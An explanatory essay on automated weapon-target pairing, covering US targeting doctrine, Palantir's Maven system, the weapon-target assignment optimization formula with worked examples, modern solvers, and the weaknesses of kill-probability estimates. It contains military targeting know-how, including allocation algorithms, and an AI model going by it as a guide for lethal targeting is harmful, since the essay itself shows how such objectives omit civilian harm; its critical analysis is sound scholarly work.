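# Automated weapon-target pairing and the problem of specifying its objective

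## How targets are matched with weapons, and which parts software now does

Weapon-target pairing is the choice of which weapon, from which unit, to use against which target. Armed forces make this choice whenever they plan an attack, sometimes over three days at an air headquarters and sometimes within minutes, when a target appears without warning. Operations researchers have studied a simplified form of it, the weapon-target assignment problem, as a mathematical optimization problem since 1958. More recently, software has begun ranking pairings for commanders during real operations. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense.

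A program that ranks options needs a quantity to rank them by, called its objective function. Whoever writes that function has to express a military purpose in numbers. But much of that purpose is decided before anyone chooses a weapon, and some of the checks on it come afterwards.

### From objective to damage assessment

*Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a doctrine document from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, defines targeting as selecting and prioritizing targets and matching the appropriate response to them. It divides the work into a repeating cycle of six phases.

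The targeting cycle starts when the commander states what the operation should achieve, which kinds of target come first, and what staff may do to them. In the next step, target development, analysts study an enemy system, such as a fuel supply network, to find the parts it depends on and work out what kind of action would produce the effect the commander wants, and for how long. A board then checks that each candidate target fits the commander's guidance and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement. A separate no-strike list records protected places such as hospitals and schools. The approved targets go onto one prioritized list, which is often longer than the available forces can handle, so the staff draws a cut line where resources will probably run out.

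The next step is weapon selection. Its main technical task is weaponeering, which means working out what type of weapon, and how many, would create the desired effect on a given target. Analysts identify the target's vulnerabilities and match weapons or non-lethal means to them. They discard combinations that are not feasible, such as a lethal weapon for a target in a country where the force has no authority to use lethal means. For the rest, they estimate the effects, including a collateral damage estimate, which uses a set procedure to forecast harm to nearby civilians and civilian objects. With or without AI, staff usually produce several possible solutions for each aimpoint, ranked by effectiveness.

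The ranking depends heavily on what the commander wants done. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of a building. The right weapon depends on whether the commander wants to make the building unusable temporarily or permanently, or to destroy what is inside. A planner who is told only "building, priority 12" does not know which of these is intended and so cannot choose the weapon well.

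Before allocation, the staff considers targets largely one at a time. During allocation, it has to weigh them against each other, because the weapon that suits a target best may be at the wrong base or needed for a more important target. In an air campaign, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe it, planners match weapons to aircraft, and then aircraft to crews, escorts and refuelling tankers. They often have to revise these matches because the best one is not available for every target. Because planners do not fully know what will be ready on the day, flying units promise a fixed number of flights in advance, each with a general-purpose weapon load, and planners fit most targets to those flights.

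The commander then approves, changes or rejects the plan. Units prepare their missions in detail, confirm that the target is still where they expect it to be and still matters, and carry out the strike. In damage assessment, analysts compare the result with the effect the commander wanted to determine whether the target returns to the list. For planned air strikes, the notional timetable from guidance to the start of execution is 72 hours. Weapon selection and allocation together take about 30 of those hours and partly overlap with the stages before and after. Targets that turn up too late for this timetable go through dynamic targeting, which involves the same decisions in less time.

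Pairing thus occupies the third and fourth phases of the cycle, after other people have drawn up the target list and before someone else gives approval. Its input is a condensed version of the purpose, consisting of a priority, a desired effect and some restrictions. Choosing the right weapon cannot correct the error of listing a target that should never have been included.

Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine says the choice of weapon should use forces efficiently, with as much force as the intended effect requires and as little collateral damage and waste as possible. A human planner can work with that aim, but a program can't use it directly to rank options because it doesn't specify how much extra waste is acceptable for a given reduction in harm. The doctrine also cautions that effectiveness estimates hold only for the particular conditions of a pairing, and that small changes in those conditions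 can invalidate them. The estimates leave out whether the aircraft or missile will survive long enough to reach the target, which analysts estimate separately. Where a strike may kill or injure civilians, the doctrine says the decision must not rest solely on a "mechanistic or numeric process."

Three legal rules bear on these decisions. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires attackers to take feasible steps to verify targets and to avoid or minimize civilian harm, including through their choice of weapon.

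### What Maven does in pairing

Maven is a decision-support system, which gathers information and recommends or ranks options while a person formally decides. The clearest public account of its role in pairing is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington. Maven brings many streams of intelligence onto a single map, where image-recognition models mark possible targets. A recommendation algorithm can then propose and rank aircraft, batteries or other units that could carry out a strike. In the Defense Department's public demonstrations, a user selects a target and compares nearby units by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then picks one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same interface.

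Other accounts suggest that the software does more than rank units. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that Maven identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and generates courses of action for it. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), these include the munitions. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* calls the component the "AI Asset Tasking Recommender" and describes it as a tool for finding the right weapon for each target. Poulson's *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* quotes Palantir's marketing, which says the company's AI platform connects language models with other military models, including one for "effects pairing". If that describes Maven too, the chatbot-like part of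 the system probably passes the pairing to a specialized model rather than working it out itself, though one line of advertising is weak evidence for this.

No deployed pairing system's full objective has been disclosed, in these accounts or elsewhere. CSIS relied on demonstrations, press reporting, a recent book and unpublished company documents, while Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco acknowledge that their knowledge of current systems is limited, partly because of classification. Time, distance and fuel may be the whole basis of Maven's ranking, a small part of it, or just columns for the user to read.

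In an invented example, one aircraft could strike in four minutes and burn 900 kilograms of fuel, while another could strike in nine minutes and burn 300. A rule that gives most weight to time would rank the first aircraft higher, and a rule that gives most weight to fuel would rank the second higher. A user who sees both figures for both aircraft still does not know which rule produced the ranking. The figures also don't show how likely each aircraft's weapon is to work against this target, or who lives near the target. The real system may well take account of both, but outsiders cannot tell.

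A Pentagon official said in September 2026 that the Maven Smart System had more than 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). NATO has had its own version since 2025 and uses it for tasks that include finding targets (heise online, *Palantir*). Poland has also signed a contract for the software, according to a 30 November report (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

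Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender as systems that combine intelligence from many sources to support military decisions, usually about targeting. That makes them comparable to Maven as decision-support systems. CSET's description places them mainly in the earlier part of the process, where staffs find and develop targets, and does not establish that they match weapons to targets.

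### How much of the choice software can make

In their CSET study, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco divide pairing into weaponeering and allocation. They think AI tools are unlikely to perform weaponeering reliably because it still requires experienced people, though software can help by collecting the information those people need. They consider allocation ideal for automation and compare it to parcel delivery, with weapons as the packages, bases as the warehouses, targets as the addresses and aircraft as the delivery vehicles. FedEx, UPS and Amazon solve problems of this form every day. Automation would help most when a commander adds a target late. The new mission takes aircraft from another, which then needs replacements, which need a different tanker, and a human staff can seldom work out all the consequences in time. Courier companies' software routinely does this kind of rescheduling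 when an urgent parcel arrives.

The paper identifies two practical limits to the comparison with couriers. Couriers do not deliver in contested territory. They also have good data about their own vehicles and workers, whereas information on whether a pilot is qualified to use a particular weapon may be kept in a squadron's own files.

The comparison with parcel delivery seems sound as a description of the scheduling problem, but it describes success less well. A courier's job is nearly done when the right parcel reaches the right door on time, whereas a weapon that arrives on time must still have the intended effect, and that effect must help with the commander's objective. A parcel-delivery algorithm does not check whether customers want what they ordered, and if applied to weapons it would not check either of these conditions.

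The boundary between weaponeering and allocation is also less firm than the verdicts imply. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recall that one of the last-minute questions in real operations is whether a crew is qualified to use one weapon as a substitute for another. If a program could make that substitution on its own because the preferred weapon had run short, it would be selecting weapons, which is weaponeering rather than allocation, unless someone had already approved the substitute for that target.

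Palantir is more confident about automation. *Special Report*, Rozouvan's article for the defence publisher Janes, draws on interviews and a demonstration in May 2026. Janes understood from the company that parts of its platform can be automated so that a person approves a target and the system connects sensor to weapon. In one example, the platform sent a message over a military data link to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on from a phone or tablet. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's UK defence business, said that a human stays in the loop and that the system can adapt to how much a military wants to automate, within legal bounds.

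This is a vendor's account of its own product, though it conflicts with the CSET study less than it first appears to. Palantir was describing how quickly an order can travel once a person has approved the target, while the CSET study assessed how well software can choose the weapon. An order can travel quickly even if the weapon is poorly chosen. The study conflicts more with Stanley's statement that Maven's courses of action include munitions. Perhaps the software proposes munitions and experienced staff correct them, or perhaps it copes with artillery but would struggle with air strikes, which the study describes as considerably more complex to plan. Comparing Maven's suggestions with those of experienced weaponeers on the same targets would help to decide between these explanations, but neither Stanley's reported remarks nor the CSIS account includes such a comparison.

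In the demonstrations CSIS describes, the user makes the pairing by comparing assets and selecting one, while in the arrangement Janes describes, the person approves a target. If the software has already picked the weapon by then, its objective function has more influence over the result, and flaws in it are harder to catch.

### What counts as a specification problem

A bad result from such software may come from its objective or from something else, such as inaccurate data or a calculation error. A program has a specification problem, or a misspecified objective, when a solution can score well on its objective function but serve the intended purpose badly. Suppose a school district buys a program to plan its bus routes. Officials want children to reach school safely and without long journeys, but they tell the program to minimize the total miles driven. It finds the shortest possible set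 of routes, and on one of them a six-year-old rides for two hours each morning. The map and the arithmetic were correct, but the objective didn't account for the length of each child's ride. To fix this, the officials must change the objective or add a constraint, which is a condition that every solution must meet, such as a limit of 45 minutes on any child's ride.

Three other faults can leave a child on a bus for just as long, or with no bus at all.

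A better objective does not correct wrong input data. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe headquarters that keep separate copies of the target list and the no-strike list, so a place that one office has moved to the no-strike list can remain a target on another office's old copy. According to Klare, US Central Command's preliminary explanation for the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, was that intelligence maps failed to show that a building once part of a military base had become a school. A pairing program using those maps would still have found a suitable weapon for the building, even with a faultless objective.

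Faithfully encoding a harmful policy is different from specifying an objective badly. If the school board decides to save money by not serving a poor neighbourhood, and the program plans no stops there, the program has done what the board intended. Similarly, a commander may set a high casualty threshold, which is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike is barred or needs higher approval. Software that applies the threshold is carrying out the policy. Calling the outcome a specification problem would shift responsibility from the people who chose the number to the formula that contains it.

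Finally, the solver may not find the best solution. The bus program might stop searching after a minute and return routes 30 miles longer than the best ones. Air planners routinely handle hundreds of targets per cycle, too many for a program to try every combination, so weapon allocation software is likely to fall short of the best plan too.

These faults can be distinguished by what would remove the harm, which could be a corrected map, a different decision by the board, a longer search, or a new objective. Trying a longer search is the most informative, because it fixes a weak solver but can make the harm worse if the objective is misspecified. The two-hour ride, for example, was the result of a thorough search for fewer miles.

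It can be hard to tell whether a bad recommendation comes from wrong data, a poorly specified objective or deliberate policy. For example, a pairing program might recommend a large weapon for a target beside an occupied apartment block. If the objective includes expected civilian harm but the figure for the block was too low, the data were wrong. If the objective has no such term, the fault appears to be in the specification, unless the commander left the term out on purpose and accepts the result, in which case it is policy. If the staff prepares a separate collateral damage estimate and rejects the recommendation, there may be no failure at all, because the program was never meant to settle the question alone. The diagnosis therefore depends on the whole process around the program and on what the people in charge wanted.

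Military writers recognize something close to a specification problem, although they do not use the term. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* says a target matters only to the extent that it enables enemy capabilities or actions that the force must affect to reach its objectives. Staff who separate targeting from those objectives end up "target servicing", or matching available resources to a list. A headquarters working this way could report every target struck and every weapon well used while the campaign got nowhere. The warning applies to human staffs as much as to software. With software, however, someone has to write the objective down as a formula, and for deployed systems that formula is secret. The models that operations researchers publish are easier to examine because their objective functions are printed in full.

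## The weapon-target assignment problem and its objective function

Most of the published models descend from one short formula. Kline (2018), in *Real-Time Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Static and Dynamic Weapon Target Assignments*, a US Air Force Institute of Technology dissertation that includes a survey of the field, traces it to an article by Alan Manne from 1958. A force has several types of weapon, a limited stock of each, and a list of targets. The problem is to decide how many weapons of each type to fire at each target so as to

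minimize Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

while keeping Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ wᵢ for every weapon type i.

The letter i stands for a type of weapon and j for a target. The target value, Vⱼ, is how much destroying target j is worth relative to the other targets. The kill probability, pᵢⱼ, is the estimated chance that one weapon of type i destroys target j. The stock of type i is wᵢ, and xᵢⱼ is the number of weapons of type i assigned to target j, which must be a whole number. Σ means "add up" and Π means "multiply together". The program can change only the x's, and all the other values are inputs.

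If a weapon has a 0.8 chance of destroying a target, the target has a 0.2 chance of surviving it. Raising 0.2 to the power x gives the chance of surviving x such weapons, and multiplying the results across weapon types gives the chance of surviving everything fired. A target worth 10 that faces one weapon with a kill probability of 0.5 and another with 0.8 survives with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so it contributes 10 × 0.1 = 1 to the formula's total. The multiplication assumes that each shot succeeds or fails independently of the others.

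The sum over all targets is the expected surviving value. Many papers maximize expected damage instead, which is equivalent because damage and surviving value always add up to the total value of the targets.

### Three weapons and two targets

Suppose a force has three identical weapons, each with a kill probability of 0.5 against either of two targets. One target is worth 10 and the other 6. There are four ways to divide the three weapons between the targets.

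| Weapons at the target worth 10 | Weapons at the target worth 6 | Expected surviving value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.25 + 6 = 7.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 + 3 = 5.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 + 1.5 = 6.5 |
| 0 | 3 | 10 + 0.75 = 10.75 |

The best split is two weapons on the larger target and one on the smaller. A planner can find it without listing the alternatives by using a greedy rule, which assigns each weapon in turn to the target where it removes the most value. The first weapon would remove 5 points from the larger target or 3 from the smaller, so it goes to the larger, and the total falls from 16 to 11. A second weapon there would remove only 2.5, so it goes to the smaller target, where it removes 3 and leaves 8. The third would remove 2.5 from the larger target or 1.5 from the smaller, so it goes to the larger and leaves 5.5.

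The greedy rule always works for identical weapons because each additional weapon assigned to a target removes less than the one before. Successive weapons remove 5, 2.5 and 1.25 points from the larger target and 3, 1.5 and 0.75 from the smaller one. The total removed by any three-weapon plan is the sum of three of those six numbers, and the greedy rule picks the three largest.

The score of 5.5 is an average that no single strike can produce. Each strike leaves a surviving value of 0, 6, 10 or 16, and under the best split there is a one-in-eight chance that both targets survive. The formula gives the same score to a reliable middling result and a gamble with the same average. That may suit a force that repeats such strikes hundreds of times, but a commander with only one chance might prefer one to the other.

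### Why mixed weapons make the problem hard

The greedy rule can fail badly when there are different types of weapon. Suppose a missile has a kill probability of 0.9 against a radar and 0.8 against a bunker, while a rocket has 0.8 against the radar and only 0.1 against the bunker. Both targets are worth 10. The greedy rule assigns the missile to the radar, which removes 9 points of expected value. It then assigns the rocket to the bunker, where it removes 1 point, rather than to the radar, where it would remove only 0.8. The expected surviving value is 1 + 9 = 10. Saving the missile for the bunker, where the rocket is ineffective, and assigning the rocket to the radar would have left only 2 + 2 = 4.

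Kline credits Lloyd and Witsenhausen (1986) with proving that the problem is NP-hard when weapon types differ. A fast method for every case of it, meaning one whose running time grows no quicker than some fixed power of the problem's size, would therefore also give a fast method for a large family of other problems for which researchers have found none in decades.

A small example shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose there are two targets of equal value and four weapons, each equally effective against both targets. A weapon with a kill probability of 1/2 divides a target's chance of survival by 2, and weapons with 2/3, 3/4 and 5/6 divide it by 3, 4 and 6. The surviving value is lowest when the divisors at each target have the same product. Here the solution is easy to see, because 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 both equal 12. With hundreds of weapons, we would have to determine whether a long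 list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal products, which belongs to the same family of hard problems. This difficulty doesn't arise with identical weapons, because only the number assigned to each target matters.

### What solvers can do now

NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and typical cases have become much easier to solve. Before Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2007) published *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, the field had many heuristics (quick rules that usually give good answers but guarantee nothing) and no exact methods to measure how far they fell short. Their exact method handled 80 weapons and 80 targets, and their heuristics gave nearly optimal answers for 200 of each within a few seconds. In *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, Bertsimas and Paskov (2025) reported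 solving problems with 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop.

Their method works with patterns, where a pattern is a complete set of weapons for one target, such as "weapons 3 and 7 at target 12". The target's surviving value under a given pattern is a fixed number, so the products and powers disappear from the problem. The program only has to pick one pattern per target without using any weapon twice. There are too many patterns to list (about a thousand per target with ten weapons, and about 10³⁰ with a hundred), so the program starts with a few good ones. It solves a relaxed version of the problem in which it may pick fractions of patterns, and from the solution it calculates a number for each weapon that measures how much the score depends on having it. It uses these numbers to search for new patterns that would improve the score, adds them, and repeats until it finds no more.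 A further search replaces any remaining fractions with whole choices.

Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, ran this method and two others on a desktop computer. This method took about half a second with 400 weapons and 400 targets, and about three minutes with 10,000 of each. The ratio of weapons to targets affects the running time as much as the size of the problem does. With 5,000 targets, the method took 22 seconds for 5,000 weapons but nearly 20 minutes for 7,500.

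They also tested an approximate method that replaces the curve in the objective function with short straight segments. Its optimality gap, the difference between its score and the best possible, was at most about 1.2 percent with a good set of starting patterns, and usually below 0.1 percent. But with a poor starting set, it returned a surviving value of 87.6 for a problem with only five weapons and five targets, where the best answer was 43.1. Both runs used the same inputs and objective, so the error came only from the solver.

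Manne's version of the problem, which leaves out crews, tankers and timetables, is now easy to solve for the hundreds of targets in an air planning cycle. To the extent that a real decision fits his formula, a weak solver is no longer a very likely explanation for a bad plan.

Heuristics remain useful when time or communication is limited. Kline counts a method as "real-time" if it finishes in the time a missile needs to launch and reach its point of impact. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with no central planner. Each aircraft or battery calculates how much each of its weapons could lower the total score and broadcasts these figures as bids. Every unit then works through the same list, repeatedly accepting the highest remaining bid and deleting all others that involve the same weapon or target. The gains from the accepted bids add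 up because Manne's objective is a sum with a separate term for each target.

On 100 random small problems, with at most five targets and nine weapons, this procedure came very close to the best median score after one or two rounds of messages. It would still fail on the radar and bunker example. It would send the missile to the radar and the rocket to the bunker, then stop, because moving either weapon alone makes the score worse and only a swap improves it. Kline's remedy for greedy mistakes is to forbid some of the assignments from the first pass and solve again. Here, forbidding the missile's attack on the radar would be enough to find the plan that leaves 4 points.

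Solvers that learn from simulated engagements have so far been slower. Pytlak and colleagues report that, for problems with several rounds of fire, these solvers have needed several hours to handle up to 60 weapons and 60 targets.

In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025) used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model from 2024, to assign ten interceptors to ten incoming targets in a simulated air defence of three sites. At each decision point, the prompt listed distances, closing speeds, the time until each target reached its site, threat levels, site priorities and the previous assignment. The model replied with one target number per interceptor. Ordinary code checked the reply, queried the model again if it was malformed, and switched to a classical solver after repeated errors. Each query took one to two seconds. The interceptors stopped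 all ten targets, and classical methods did about as well.

It is hard to tell how much the language model contributed. The prompt included an instruction to keep the previous assignment unless a change was clearly better, and the first assignment came from either a classical solver or a random draw. If the reported run started from the classical answer, a program that only copied its input would have done just as well. Autenrieb and Ostermann leave thorough benchmarking to future work.

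Their classical baseline minimizes a weighted sum of distance, relative speed, threat level and relevance to the mission. Like their other objective, it differs from Manne's, and it includes no kill probability. As printed, the formula adds the threat level to the sum being minimized. If larger numbers mean greater threats, as they seem to in the prompt, the program would leave the most dangerous targets unassigned whenever targets outnumbered interceptors. This may be only a slip of notation, and the test could not have revealed it, because when ten interceptors take ten different targets, the threat levels add up to the same total whatever the assignment.

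The language model needs no weights for factors such as distance and priority, which Autenrieb and Ostermann count as an advantage. The trade-off between these factors still exists, but a reviewer can no longer find it by reading a formula, and a mistake like the one above would be harder to spot.

### How the variants change the best answer

Manne's formula is the same for attack and defence. In defence, the "targets" are incoming missiles and the "weapons" are interceptors. Much of the literature is about defence, according to *Real-Time Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Static and Dynamic Weapon Target Assignments*, a summary of Kline's work in the magazine Mobility Engineering Technology. Several of the formula's simplifications are easier to accept in defence, because something identified as an incoming missile is rarely anything else, and the people most at risk are usually the ones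 the interception would protect. Neither is true of an attack on a building in a foreign city.

Even in defence, the surviving value of the missiles is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the defender wants, which is to preserve whatever the missiles are heading for. Suppose two missiles are flying towards an air base worth 10 and one towards a depot worth 6. Any missile that gets through will destroy its site, and the defender has a single interceptor that never misses. If each missile's value equals the worth of the site it threatens, a program that minimizes surviving missile value fires at one of the two missiles heading for the base, because that removes 10 points instead of 6. The other one destroys the base, the third destroys the depot, and the defender loses everything. A program that maximized the value of the surviving sites would shoot down the depot's missile and save 6 points.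 The solver and the data are faultless in both cases, so this is a specification problem, though a small one. Researchers have also long used objectives based on protected assets, and one of Kline's models minimizes hits on a protected asset.

Other variants keep the targets but change the score, the limits or the timing. The table applies several of them to the three identical weapons from the earlier example.

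| Change to the problem | Best plan for the three weapons |
|---|---|
| None | Two at the target worth 10, one at the target worth 6 |
| Maximize the chance of destroying both targets | Two and one, or one and two, equally good |
| Require at least a 70% chance of destroying the target worth 6 | One at the target worth 10, two at the target worth 6 |
| Charge 2.75 points for each weapon fired | One at each target, one unfired |
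| Allow for a later target worth 8 that appears with 70% probability | One at each target, one held back |
| Check the result after every shot | Fire at the target worth 10 until it is destroyed, then at the other |
| The smaller target is worth either 1 or 11, and the plan must limit the worst case | One at the target worth 10, two at the other |

Norkin (2026) includes both the all-or-nothing objective and the required chance of success in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, and points out that an average can be a poor guide when some targets must be hit almost with certainty. The targets' values don't affect the chance of destroying both, which is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 for either split. The 70 percent requirement is a constraint, so it must be met even though this worsens the surviving value from 5.5 to 6.5.

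In the standard form, any extra weapon with some chance of success lowers the surviving value a little, so the best plan fires every weapon. "No one fires everything they have for economic reasons," Pytlak and colleagues remark. In one of their simulations, with 40 weapons, 20 targets and three rounds of fire, the program fired all of the roughly 13 remaining weapons in the last round, although on average less than one target was still standing. To correct this, they suggest adding the cost of each weapon to the objective, as Mammadov and colleagues do. In the table, the charge of 2.75 prevents the third shot because that shot would remove only 2.5 points.

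Someone then has to decide how many points of target value a weapon is worth, and that number determines when the firing stops. Norkin describes a way to postpone this choice by having the program solve the problem repeatedly with different limits on the number of weapons. This yields a Pareto front, the set of options in which no goal can improve without another getting worse. In the example, using zero, one, two and three weapons leaves 16, 11, 8 and 5.5 points of target value. A commander can compare these results and decide whether the last weapon is worth using.

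The later target and the check after every shot in the table come from models with more than one stage. Manne's problem is static, meaning that all the weapons are committed at once. In Kline's two-stage version, a second wave may arrive, and the defender must decide how many interceptors to keep while knowing only the probabilities for that wave. In "shoot-look-shoot", the force fires, sees what survived, and fires again, which avoids wasting shots on targets already destroyed. With a check after each of the three weapons is fired, the expected surviving value falls from 5.5 points to 4.25, and a quarter of the time the force destroys both targets with one weapon left.

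Pytlak and colleagues measured this effect over three rounds, with 200 simulated runs per case. With 400 weapons against 400 targets, checking between rounds cut the average surviving value roughly in half, from about 2,460 to about 1,300. The number of surviving targets stayed near 40, so a headquarters that counted destroyed targets would have seen no benefit. With only 20 weapons against 80 targets, checking made practically no difference. The simulation supplied a correct list of survivors after every round and added no new targets, so the gain in real operations would probably be smaller.

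The last row of the table reflects doubt about the inputs. Park and El-Amine (2023), in *The Robust Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, study planning for the average case, the worst case, or the least regret afterwards when information about the targets is uncertain. If the smaller target is worth 1 or 11 with equal chance, its average value is still 6 and the average-case plan stays at two and one. A worst-case planner shifts a weapon to the uncertain target. Both solutions are correct, and choosing between them is a decision about risk. The standard form uses the average without stating that choice.

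One of the more practical models departs almost entirely from Manne's formula. In *Optimizing Assignment of Tomahawk Cruise Missile Missions to Firing Units*, Newman, Rosenthal and colleagues (2009) interviewed the US Navy officers who plan Tomahawk strikes, and their superiors, and turned the answers into eight goals. The first is to leave no task without a missile. The others include sparing ships that are busy elsewhere, using up the missiles of ships that are about to leave, and keeping the fleet able to launch another strike. The program can handle the goals in order of priority, improving a lower goal only if the higher ones do not suffer. Newman and colleagues acknowledge that a strict order rules out a small sacrifice on a higher goal for a large gain on a lower one.

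Newman and colleagues compared the program with human planners on 13 cases from two naval exercises. The program assigned missiles to every task in all 13, while the humans left some tasks without missiles in ten. Planners could override any part of the program's answer, which the researchers considered essential because, in their experience, planners avoid tools they cannot control. The eight goals include no target values or kill probabilities, since the targets and the suitable types of missile were decided before the program ran. These officers mostly wanted a strike that left the fleet well prepared for the next one, which Manne's formula cannot express.

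### What the formula contains and what it has no symbol for

The standard form of the problem contains only target values, kill probabilities and weapon stocks. A planner has to build any other knowledge into one of those numbers or leave it out of the calculation.

The objective function does not account for civilians. If two launchers have the same value and the same kill probability, the program treats them alike, even if one stands in an empty field and the other beside a clinic. The common variants also leave civilians out. Kline's introduction classifies the models by whether they include later engagements and whether the weapons differ. Mammadov and colleagues list the objectives that researchers have pursued since 1958, which include surviving value, the number of targets destroyed, the safety of defended assets and the cost of weapons. The list does not include harm to civilians,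 although some models outside the mainstream have a term for it.

Mammadov and colleagues also write in their introduction that advanced assignment algorithms "minimize collateral damage". Their objective function, however, includes only surviving target value and weapon cost, added together. It gives the same score to two weapons with equal kill probabilities and equal costs, even if one would also destroy nearby houses. Intercepting a missile headed for a city does protect people, but the score reflects this only if someone has included it in the missile's value.

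The Tomahawk model also leaves out civilians, but the omission matters less there because the model mainly selects which ship launches a missile at an aimpoint that others have already picked. The choice of ship seldom affects who near the aimpoint is harmed, whereas the choice between a large and a small weapon often does.

The formula also has no term for uncertainty about what a target is. A planner who is 60 percent sure that an object is a launcher worth 10 could enter its value as 6, but the program would then treat it like a target known to be genuine and worth 6. If the object turns out to be a family's truck, the calculation counts only the wasted weapon as a loss. Park and El-Amine's methods can make a plan less sensitive to uncertain information, but they can account for a mistaken strike only if the formula assigns it a separate penalty.

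The objective function also omits later consequences. The score is final once the weapons have landed, so destroying a bridge earns its full value even if the attacker's own troops need to cross it a week later. Two-stage models include a later stage, but it only adds more targets, each with its own value and kill probability.

Of the things the basic problem leaves out, the option to wait is the one its variants come closest to including. In the one-stage form, a weapon that is not assigned to a target now has no use. The model of Pytlak and colleagues lets kill probabilities change from round to round, so holding fire can improve the result. With 20 weapons against 80 targets, the program still had about 17 weapons after the first round when the probabilities were due to rise, and about 11 when they were due to fall. It could postpone a shot to get a better chance of a hit, but not to wait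 for a street to empty, because none of its inputs depends on who is in the street.

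## Kill probability and what it leaves out

A kill probability is a conditional probability. A value of 0.7 means that the weapon will destroy or disable the target in 70 percent of the cases in which the analysts' assumptions hold. Manne's formula includes the 0.7 but not the assumptions, and so treats the probability as a fixed fact about the weapon and the target.

The four main assumptions behind a kill probability are that the object is correctly labeled, that its recorded location is right, that the weapon reaches it without breaking down or being shot down, and that everyone means the same thing by "kill". One planner may count a bridge as killed when no truck can cross it for a day, another only when its spans are in the river. The same weapon might have a 0.9 chance of the first result and a 0.3 chance of the second.

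Any of these can fail while the others hold. The school in Minab stood where the maps showed a building, but the label was out of date. Two other cases come from the 1991 Gulf War, when US forces used Patriot air defence missiles against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, describes a software error at a Patriot battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, that grew worse the longer the system ran. After more than 100 hours, the battery looked for an incoming Scud in the wrong place and failed to track it, so the interceptor's kill probability made no difference. In testimony to Congress, the MIT physicist Theodore Postol (1992) described a Patriot that appeared to have homed in on a piece of fuel tank while the warhead flew on and exploded on the ground. That interceptor may have worked perfectly against the wrong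 object.

### A better weapon and a wrong label

Suppose analysts label an object as a rocket launcher, and such labels are right 80 percent of the time. The available weapon has a kill probability of 0.7 against the object, whatever it is. The chance of destroying a launcher is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the chance of destroying something else by mistake is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. A weapon with a kill probability of 0.9 raises these chances to 0.72 and 0.18.

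Over 100 such strikes, the better weapon destroys 16 more launchers and 4 more other objects. The program's score counts these as 20 more kills and no mistakes. If the force kept the old weapon but its labels were right 90 percent of the time, 100 strikes would destroy 63 launchers and 7 other objects, which is more launchers and half as many other objects as the old weapon destroys with the current labels. A program that can only choose between weapons can't find this improvement.

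### Where the numbers come from

Kill probabilities come from tests, simulations and combat records, usually in some combination. Tests are the most direct source, but expensive weapons are tested only a few times. If a hypothetical weapon destroys its target in eight tests out of ten, the best single estimate is 0.8, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.97. The program receives only the 0.8, and when it searches many pairings it will tend to favour those whose estimates are too high.

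More tests would narrow that range, but only for the conditions of the tests. Grego (2014), in *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record*, argues that an interceptor has no single kill probability, because the value changes with the geometry of the encounter, the time of day (which affects the target's infrared signal), debris from the launch, and anything the enemy does to confuse the sensors. She was writing about the US system for defending against intercontinental missiles, whose developers scripted its tests to produce engineering data. In one test, the interceptor struck the target a glancing blow without destroying it, which the Pentagon's own director of operational testing called "a hit, but not a kill." The Pentagon counted that test among nine successes in 17, while Grego excluded it and counted eight.

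Analysts use simulations to estimate kill probability in conditions that nobody has tested. They model the weapon's accuracy, how its effect weakens with distance and how much damage the target can take, then run the model thousands of times with random variations. More runs reduce the random error in the result but don't correct a mistaken assumption, such as an underestimate of a wall's thickness. Analysts also use the model's damage functions to estimate harm to people nearby.

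Combat conditions are realistic, but the records are poor because crews are under fire and the wreckage may lie in a desert, in the sea or in enemy territory.

### Shots that fail together

Manne's formula assumes that successive shots fail independently. If each of two shots has a 0.7 chance of killing the target, the target survives both with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the chance of a kill is 0.91. But if shots fail only when the recorded location is wrong, two weapons aimed at the same coordinates will either both succeed or both fail, and the chance of a kill stays at 0.7.

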